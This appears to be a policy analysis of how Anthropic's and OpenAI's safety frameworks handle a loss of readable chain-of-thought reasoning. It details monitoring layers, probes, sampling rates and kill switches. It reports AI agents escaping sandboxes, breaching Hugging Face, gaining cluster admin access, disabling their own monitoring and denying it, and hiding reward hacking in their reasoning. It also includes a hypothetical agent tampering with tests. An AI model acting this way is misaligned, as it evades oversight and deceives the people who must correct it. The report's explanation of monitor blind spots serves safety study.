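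The veto conflicts with the terms Anthropic has set for a full external review. Under the policy, reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns, including concerns about the company's conduct. These terms become mandatory only in some cases, such as when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and omits so much that readers of the public version can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can also ask for a review. METR expects different terms for its future work, after Anthropic described greater access for independent evaluators in a separate announcement.

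Anthropic also included Claude's review of the August assessment. The review may have found some errors, but it can't provide much independent assurance. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems might manipulate the evidence in a risk assessment, and Claude might do the same in its review.

Anthropic has corrected its claims at least once. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview update, it issued a revision, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The revision included the clarification about red-teaming mentioned in the previous section. It also narrowed some statements about risk, which had covered every future alignment risk, to failures like those Anthropic had already found in Mythos Preview.

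### Fallbacks without a trigger

Anthropic comes closest to naming a replacement for readable reasoning in its discussions of interpretability. In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that if Opus 4 had not resembled earlier models, it would have hoped to rely more on evidence from model internals to rule out sandbagging. This hope was tied to an unfamiliar architecture or training process rather than to unreadable reasoning, although a new architecture is one of the developments most likely to make reasoning unreadable. The current policy includes interpretability in alignment assessments but does not give it a larger role if the reasoning text becomes uninformative.

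Checks on actions are better developed. The August report divides the monitoring of internal use into asynchronous monitoring, which finds problems after the event, and measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, code review and classifiers. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This safeguard has a clear trigger, a dangerous action, so it would work whether or not the reasoning was readable, but it covers only a narrow range of behaviour.

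Anthropic has also asked outside evaluators to monitor models' thoughts, actions and network traffic in real time. This request is more specific than anything in its policy about monitoring the company's own use of the same models.

Anthropic could also respond to chain-of-thought exposure by returning to an earlier checkpoint, for example whenever the share of exposed episodes exceeds its 0.1% target. It has taken similar steps for other training problems. In February 2026, it undid three days of Mythos Preview's training after finding signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use.

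The policy's plans for comprehensive logging and for interpretability apply if its threshold for automated research is met, but a loss of readable reasoning would not activate them. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI capabilities progress at double the earlier rate, probably because of automation, and seem likely to accelerate further. The company may be near this point. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. This is not quite the same measure, since a company can speed up without the whole field doing so. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026),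 an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, adds that the company activated part of its policy shortly before it went public. If that part is the automated research threshold, the logging and interpretability plans would apply.

Anthropic treats a pause as a last resort. At the stock market launch, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models are safe and under human control, but the written policy is narrower. Under it, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in any circumstances but commits to a delay in only two cases, both involving models past the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs.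 If Anthropic had a significant lead and its safety argument depended on reading the chain of thought, losing that ability would oblige it to wait until it had another strong argument or had lost the lead.

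## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI divides its policy between two documents. The voluntary Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting development of a sufficiently dangerous model, but mentions readable reasoning only once, as an example of a possible safeguard. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, defines two tiers of risk partly by whether a model can evade chain-of-thought monitoring, but attaches no specific response to either tier. Neither document names a safeguard to replace the monitoring. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but no revision appeared to have been published by 5 December.

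### What version 2 tracks

The newest edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sorts the abilities that could lead to such harm into Tracked Categories and Research Categories.

The Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI measures models' abilities in these areas before every deployment the framework covers. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

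Each Tracked Category has a High and a Critical threshold. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a model at Critical creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, for example, a model at High can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and one at Critical can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

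Misalignment falls mostly under the Research Categories, for abilities that OpenAI thinks need more study before it can measure them rigorously. One of them, "Undermining Safeguards", covers deception, collusion with the models that oversee a system, and planting flaws in the safeguards' code. It would also cover a model disguising its reasoning to fool a monitor. If that model were also at High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards work despite this ability. However, OpenAI calls this a "potential response" and has set no threshold for the ability.

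### Who decides whether the safeguards are good enough

Once a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI identifies how the harm could occur in the planned deployment and chooses safeguards against each route. It also chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and the minimum result required. It describes the plan, the risk that would remain and any notable gaps in the evidence in a Safeguards Report.

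The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can ask for more tests or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards, or different conditions of use. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members, and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

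This procedure suits chain-of-thought monitoring in one respect, because OpenAI has to decide, before relying on a monitor, how good it must be. But OpenAI does not promise to publish that standard. For a model above the High threshold, it promises to release information about its safeguards, which it may summarise or redact.

### The appendix on misaligned models

In an appendix, OpenAI gives examples of safeguards against a misaligned model. It aims to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one of five claims.

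| Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot act autonomously | None, since the claim concerns ability | Tests of long-range autonomy show that it cannot act alone in the way the threat requires |
| It has good values | Training on values that carry over to new situations; steering or interpretability to control deception and scheming | Red teams try to provoke harmful acts; user reports, monitoring and inspection of past deployments show no significant unexpected failures |
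| It follows instructions | Training to obey instructions and detailed behaviour rules, understand users, avoid unnecessary risk and estimate uncertainty | Large-scale use or realistic tests show that it consistently does what users want without causing harm |
| Oversight is reliable | An AI monitor of the agent's actions; human approval of actions; faithful, readable reasoning for people to review; uneditable logs that monitors check later | Monitors catch a high share of harmful behaviour by adversarial agents; alarms block the action, or studies show that qualified people respond in time; later checks meet agreed deadlines |
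| The system's design prevents harm | Limits on internet access, tools, credentials, files and memory | Red teams attack the limits; the model tries to bypass simpler, weaker versions of them |

The framework does not use the term "chain of thought". Its closest example is reasoning that people can review, which differs slightly from chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI practises it, because the AI monitor in the same row supervises "agent actions" instead of the reasoning. OpenAI also wants the reasoning to be faithful, which is more than monitoring requires, as the storage example in the first section showed.

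None of the suggested evidence directly tests whether reasoning is faithful or readable, but the red-team test could do so indirectly. OpenAI suggests that testers might train an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" and check that monitors still catch it. A high catch rate means the monitor can handle disguised reasoning, provided that it reads the chain of thought and the agent has learned to disguise it. The result provides no information about the reasoning if the monitor reads only actions.

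Monitoring is therefore one of several options, and readable reasoning is one example listed under it. OpenAI warns that the examples are not a definitive list and that many of the techniques need further research. Suppose Heron, the software agent from the Google DeepMind sections, reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI could argue that Heron runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) without credentials or internet access. If the sandbox withstood attack, OpenAI would not need to read Heron's reasoning.

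An argument of this kind would still hold if OpenAI's models switched to unreadable reasoning, so OpenAI can follow version 2 without keeping their reasoning readable. But a safeguards case that relies on the sandbox fails if the model gets out.

### When the appendix applies

Version 2 firmly requires these misalignment safeguards only for the large-scale internal deployment of a model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI explains that such a model, if it could also act alone for long periods, might bypass sandboxes and monitoring services and so compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

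The explanation is sound, but OpenAI's treatment of AI self-improvement is still odd. A model reaches High in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level OpenAI requires only security controls, even though such a model might regularly edit the code that trains its successors. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both treat research work inside the company as a main setting for sabotage.

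OpenAI partly fills this gap in the Research Categories. Its potential response to long-range autonomy is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report for a model at High or Critical in any Tracked Category. This presumably means a model that has both long-range autonomy and the dangerous ability. As with "Undermining Safeguards", OpenAI has not yet set a level for long-range autonomy, and it expects to decide on deployment milestones as the category matures.

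The limit to large-scale internal deployment mattered in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The model was being tested, and it is not obvious that a test counts as an internal deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not covered every run that used tools.

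### How much assurance is enough?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, reviewed version 2 when it came out. The reviewer found the structure more sensible than before and welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment, as the previous version had only one sentence on alignment. But the reviewer called the proposed misalignment safeguards inadequate and thought that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally did not state a level of assurance. The reviewer was also concerned about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards.

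The complaint about assurance is largely right. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but does not define how small that risk must be. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, has a target of less than one chance in ten million a year.

The equivalent phrase in the appendix is a "high recall rate", meaning that monitors should catch most harmful behaviour. Even a specific recall figure would not be enough to determine the level of assurance, which also depends on what OpenAI does after an alarm. Suppose a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each sabotage attempt, regardless of whether it caught earlier ones. If OpenAI withdraws the model at the first alarm, the model has a 5% chance of succeeding before anyone stops it. If OpenAI corrects the model and lets it carry on, the model has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

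If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements in that area. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI treats any single evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. It therefore makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Another reason it gives for relying on judgement is that it wants evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claimed that version 2 had stronger requirements for minimising risk in practice.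 OpenAI had previously judged safeguards by repeating capability tests on the protected model. It now called that method flawed and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard.

These are good reasons not to set one universal number, but they don't explain why the standards for individual safeguards should stay private. OpenAI's process already requires a minimum result for each safeguard. If it published the minimum for a chain-of-thought monitor, outsiders could see whether a later model fell below it.

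Under version 2, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard has stopped working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. This is the closest version 2 comes to a fallback, and it would apply to a failing chain-of-thought monitor if OpenAI was relying on it. If the review found the safeguards insufficient for a model at High that OpenAI had not yet deployed, that should prevent release until better safeguards were in place. For a model already in use, OpenAI does not commit to withdrawing it, restricting it or switching to another form of monitoring.

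### A halt with no clear end

For Critical models, OpenAI's promise is much stronger. In all three Tracked Categories, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework mentioned a pause only as an option.

It is much less clear when the halt should end. Version 2 contains no Critical standard, and the appendix's examples are for High models. OpenAI wrote that its approach to Critical models would have to withstand both malicious people and misaligned models, but gave no details. The literal condition is that OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards. A separate rule requires the safeguards to minimise the risk during development, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do.

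OpenAI left the standard unwritten in 2025 because none of its models had reached Critical and it expected to update the framework before one did. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model. OpenAI made both judgements under the same framework, without the expected update.

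In the meantime, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads stopped until they could meet stricter security requirements, but some training and evaluation that already met them continued. Version 2 does not settle whether OpenAI satisfied the condition. OpenAI could argue that it did, because it had specified the safeguards by then, but a stricter reading would require a published Critical standard before any development of the model continued.

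A model's reasoning could also become unreadable, and so impossible to monitor, without the model crossing any Critical capability threshold, in which case the promise to halt would not apply.

### Loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI (2026) announced its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For loss of control, OpenAI defines three tiers, each combining the ability to work independently with the ability to evade oversight.

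| Tier | Independent work | Evading oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade various methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that even a monitor that reads its chain of thought cannot reliably tell whether it is escaping human control |

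Tier 3 closely resembles Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning level 2, which the company had dropped about six weeks earlier. In both definitions, the developer can no longer rely on monitoring to rule out that a model is escaping its control. OpenAI's definitions also imply that chain-of-thought monitoring may become unreliable sooner, at Tier 2, when models work about as well as human experts and can already evade it.

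The tiers are harder to apply because they combine abilities. If Heron could fool its monitor every time but still made mistakes that no expert would make, it would have the evasion ability of Tier 2 without the competence. If a new architecture removed written reasoning, the monitor would have nothing to read, but the model might be no stealthier than before, so it is unclear whether the model would move up a tier.

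OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially. It makes an exception for risks related to self-improvement, although the tier definitions do not mention self-improvement. No tier has safeguards of its own. OpenAI reviews the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but reaching Tier 2 or 3 does not automatically lead to new monitoring, restrictions or a pause.

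The section on safety mitigations doesn't mention the chain of thought either. OpenAI promises measures suited to the model and its deployment. It uses threat intelligence, classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations and expert advice to find out whether it needs more measures. Automated detection could include a monitor that reads the chain of thought, but it could also include one that only scans the model's answers.

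As a general fallback, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless further measures reduce that risk enough. OpenAI also has to record why it considers the risk acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. If the justification relied on chain-of-thought monitoring, unreadable reasoning would be an obvious condition to list. The record could then give early warning, but OpenAI does not promise to publish it in full or to take a particular step when a condition occurs.

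For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also has to update its report on the model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. OpenAI's examples are a serious incident and further training that changes a model's abilities, but a large drop in monitorability could also qualify. OpenAI would then have to do a new risk assessment and revise the report, which is more than version 2 requires, though it might not have to restrict the model.

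### How the two documents fit together

OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of this approach to legal obligations. It is the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires, and it publicly summarizes the one OpenAI needs under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

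*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, observes that legislators increasingly use such documents to hold companies to account. This matters for OpenAI because its clearest promise to halt development, which applies at the Critical level, is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework rather than the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for the law. The Frontier Governance Framework has the clearest description of monitoring failure, in tiers that mention chain-of-thought monitoring, but OpenAI labels these tiers exploratory and attaches no specific duties to them. The full version behind the EU summary might contain more detail.

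The Frontier Governance Framework also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework. Its definition includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. However, the framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and it applies to internal use only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight.

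Legal requirements can also bring back topics that a company has dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that the risk did not meet its criteria and that it needed a response from society. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework, though without any tiers. The same could happen with monitorability if regulators explicitly asked for it.

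### The revision announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It wanted to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to take better account of future models and the environments they run in. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI described the wider changes as part of a general tightening of standards, not just a reaction to the breach.

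Axios also reported that most of the framework dates back to 2023. That may be true of the general idea of Critical thresholds, but OpenAI added the appendix on misaligned models in 2025, when it already expected powerful agents. Even then, it required the appendix in only one situation. OpenAI therefore has to revise more than outdated text.

The company has since put its new rules in blog posts. In August, it began to require monitoring for much of its training and internal use. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage and tests of monitorability during training and before deployment. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions. Under version 2 of the Preparedness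 Framework, the group reviews every covered deployment, although the November post also covers earlier stages of research.

It is also unclear whether the staff responsible for the framework are still in place. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's latest proposal would give monitoring a more formal role than either framework does. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would set common benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other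 evaluations. They would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems.

OpenAI argues that common standards would let a developer be cautious without falling behind its rivals, and it says its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. This explains why it wants others to accept the threshold, but it could also write the threshold into its own Preparedness Framework, and the framework's revision would be the natural place to do so.

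## OpenAI's monitoring rules for training and internal use since August 2026

Since August 2026, OpenAI has required automated monitoring whenever its Astra models use tools inside the company, and in much of the training and testing of slightly weaker models. The monitors read the models' reasoning along with their actions. In frontier training and internal coding, they reportedly do this without an earlier check of the model's internal activity, so the reasoning matters more there. OpenAI has other safeguards, some of them mandatory, but its rules for stopping a run mostly depend on an alarm, and a model with uninformative reasoning would probably set off fewer alarms.

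### What nobody was reading in July

The Hugging Face incident began in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on an internal research model. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the agents got online through an unknown flaw in a server that handled software packages. They later reached test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* adds that they coordinated on a message board they improvised in the package manager, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

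OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active during these tests, so the incident is not evidence that reading the agents' reasoning would have failed.

Speed was a problem too. In March, OpenAI had described a monitor that read its internal coding agents' reasoning and tool use. But Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that it did this only after a session had ended. Such a monitor can help a company learn from misbehaviour, but it can't interrupt an attack in progress.

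### The August rules

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then decided workload by workload what could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week training pause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns.

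In the same announcement, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its model Sol. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a model it thought might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

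The second limit is stronger because the run stops unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. The first is only a target, and it is measured from when the system detects the behaviour, not from when the behaviour begins. Even if the teams meet both limits, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after detection.

According to Diario TI, by late October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, along with all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. It monitored "most" workloads for models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The August rule and the October figures use different cut-offs, so it is unclear from them whether OpenAI had fully met its requirement for models at Sol's level.

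OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to generate the text and actions being monitored, though this varies a lot between workloads. This is a considerable expense at OpenAI's scale of training, which is why the system uses checks that need little compute to decide where to run those that need more.

### Four layers and a person on call

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers of automated checks followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives a detailed account of them:

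- *Layer 0, activation probes.* These small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
- *Layer 1, a reviewer.* An AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
- *Layer 2, an investigating agent.* It reconstructs what happened from the agent's longer history and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. A security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
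- *Layer 3, a wider investigation.* For sensitive workloads, the system compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents before it decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on. Some critical alerts also pause the workload automatically. Where Layer 3 doesn't run, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

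OpenAI is still working out whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. This sampling is useful for finding repeated misconduct but is unlikely to stop a single act. If the probes always missed some form of misconduct, one instance would have a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. With 50 instances, the chance that the reviewer would see at least one would be about 92%.

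### Where the probes drop out

OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, bypassing the probes, according to NDTV Profit. In August, OpenAI had described a design in which activation classifiers ran first, on every token. It may have changed the design since, or the August description may have covered only the general pattern. NDTV Profit attributes the exception to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they raise too many false alarms on this work or that they miss too much.

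The exception makes monitoring stricter in one respect, because the reviewer checks all the traffic instead of only what the probes flag plus the random 5%. However, only the probes can detect a warning sign that the model has neither written down nor acted on. Without them, the first check has to rely on the chain of thought and the tool calls.

Suppose Heron, the software agent from the earlier examples, is in a frontier training run and needs a package that its sandbox lacks. It discovers that a server meant for internal files also forwards requests to the internet. If Heron writes "This server reaches the public internet, which I am not supposed to have", the reviewer has an obvious reason to flag the turn. But Heron could send the request without writing this, and the reviewer would then see one more download among hundreds. The network logs would show where the request went, but Layer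 3 uses them only for cases that the earlier layers have escalated.

For these two kinds of work, the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context window. A turn can be long, so an agent could do a good deal before the reviewer reads any of it. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

Internal coding probably depends more on readable reasoning than training does. Training happens in an isolated environment, but IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet, to Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that the risk rises with internal deployment, and relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring.

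Agents with this kind of access may also be able to affect the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it.

### One replay and one real escape

OpenAI tested the new system by running its current monitors on a replay of the recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene.

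The replay is good evidence that missing coverage was a large part of the problem in July. OpenAI can also repeat it after each change to the system to check whether the monitors have become worse at recognising an attack they used to catch.

The replay provides much less evidence about the next incident. OpenAI strengthened the system after July and knew what those agents had done, so the replay can't show how well the monitors would detect something new. The recorded agents also couldn't react to the monitors. An agent with information about them might have explained less in its chain of thought or spread its actions out. And a replay that contains only an attack doesn't measure false alarms, which affect how quickly tired staff respond to a real alarm. Running the replay again without the chain of thought would show how much of the early warning came from the reasoning and how much from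 the actions.

The September escape is better evidence because it happened during live training. On 20 September, a model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to get limited internet access from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

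In this case, isolation failed and monitoring caught the failure, which is why a developer wants both. But an escape to the internet is relatively easy to detect because it breaks a clear rule and leaves a record in the network logs. A model that quietly weakened a safety experiment might do neither. A single detected escape also can't show how often the monitors miss one.

Diario TI points out that OpenAI has published no independent validation of the replay. The assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* may provide some outside evidence on the monitors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, will assess four claims. One, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat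 Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that "Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable", which is close to what OpenAI's reviewer depends on. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

### Why graders must not see the reasoning

OpenAI does not allow the automated graders that score a model's attempts in training to see the chain of thought. A monitor may read it, because the monitor's verdict is not used to train the model.

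Suppose Heron attempts a programming task 100 times. It does the work in 80 attempts and tampers with the tests in the other 20, but its reasoning mentions the tampering in only ten of those. A grader that checks only the result gives all 100 attempts full marks. If it also checked the reasoning, it would mark down the ten attempts that mention tampering, but the ten that don't mention it would still get full marks. Training would then teach Heron to stop mentioning its cheating, and might not make it cheat any less.

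NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI observed agents that kept exploiting rewards while their reasoning concealed it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* had already explained that reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is under no "optimization pressure".

For the same reason, when one of OpenAI's misalignment monitors flags a training sample, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. The monitors also run asynchronously, so training doesn't have to wait for investigations.

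This protects the monitor, but Heron still gets full marks for tampering. Tampering may become more common, though Heron has no new reason to hide it. OpenAI has to remove the incentive some other way, for instance by repairing the task so that tampering no longer raises the score. OpenAI says it is also improving its reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. If those models score only the agent's actions, they can do this without putting direct pressure on its reasoning.

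Some indirect pressure may remain. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described using the flags raised during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. This is sensible, but over many runs it could favour models whose reasoning doesn't raise flags, an effect Korbak and colleagues warned of.

Graders can also see the reasoning by accident, as happened at OpenAI. OpenAI staff investigated the consequences and shared an early draft of their report with Redwood Research. In response, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* welcomes the disclosure but raises the concern that AI companies may lack the organisational practices to reliably prevent such problems before they affect several frontier models.

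### Safety cases as a condition for running a job

On 28 September, a week into the pause, OpenAI published guidance on safety cases for training. It said structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The guidance covers technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. But OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models behave in ways that are hard to predict.

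OpenAI turned part of this aspiration into a working rule within six weeks. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in early November. Every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person halts the job, Control Room rejects its further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds.

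OpenAI put this control in the software that runs its models because researchers constantly change the code for individual experiments. Control Room also *fails closed*, meaning that all requests are refused if it is unavailable, so a researcher can't get around it by accident.

The link to a safety case ensures that somebody has approved an argument for the run, but not that the argument is strong. The required strength presumably depends on the framework for training practices, which OpenAI was still writing in September.

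Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) call monitorability a "core pillar" of these safety cases in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*. They note that developers can also monitor actions or activations, but that OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well. They expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. In their experiments, better early training and some architecture changes helped models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what they write. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. These are all ordinary ways of building a stronger model, so OpenAI can't easily avoid the problem by giving up one of them. Thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar finding by OpenAI,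 that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### What would remain if the reasoning became uninformative

On 18 November, OpenAI set out the four kinds of safeguard it uses to manage risk during research, internal use and public release: alignment, sandboxing, measures that block actions, and monitoring. The company said the Hugging Face incident had shown that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models. Most of these safeguards could still work if a model's reasoning became uninformative, but OpenAI has committed more firmly to some than to others.

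| Safeguard | What OpenAI requires or does | What is missing or still an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Activation monitoring | Probes screen many workloads before the reviewer | Frontier training and internal Codex reportedly skip them; OpenAI is still testing whether they catch unfamiliar misalignment |
| Isolation | No live internet in frontier training; stronger sandboxes for untrusted code | Internal use allows much wider access |
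| Alignment training | Applied at more stages of reinforcement learning for the most capable models | OpenAI requires "stronger evidence" of aligned behaviour but gives no level |
| Stopping the run | Staff must pause if they can't rule out a serious violation in 30 minutes; Control Room stops output within 35 seconds | The triggers are suspected violations, not a loss of readable reasoning |

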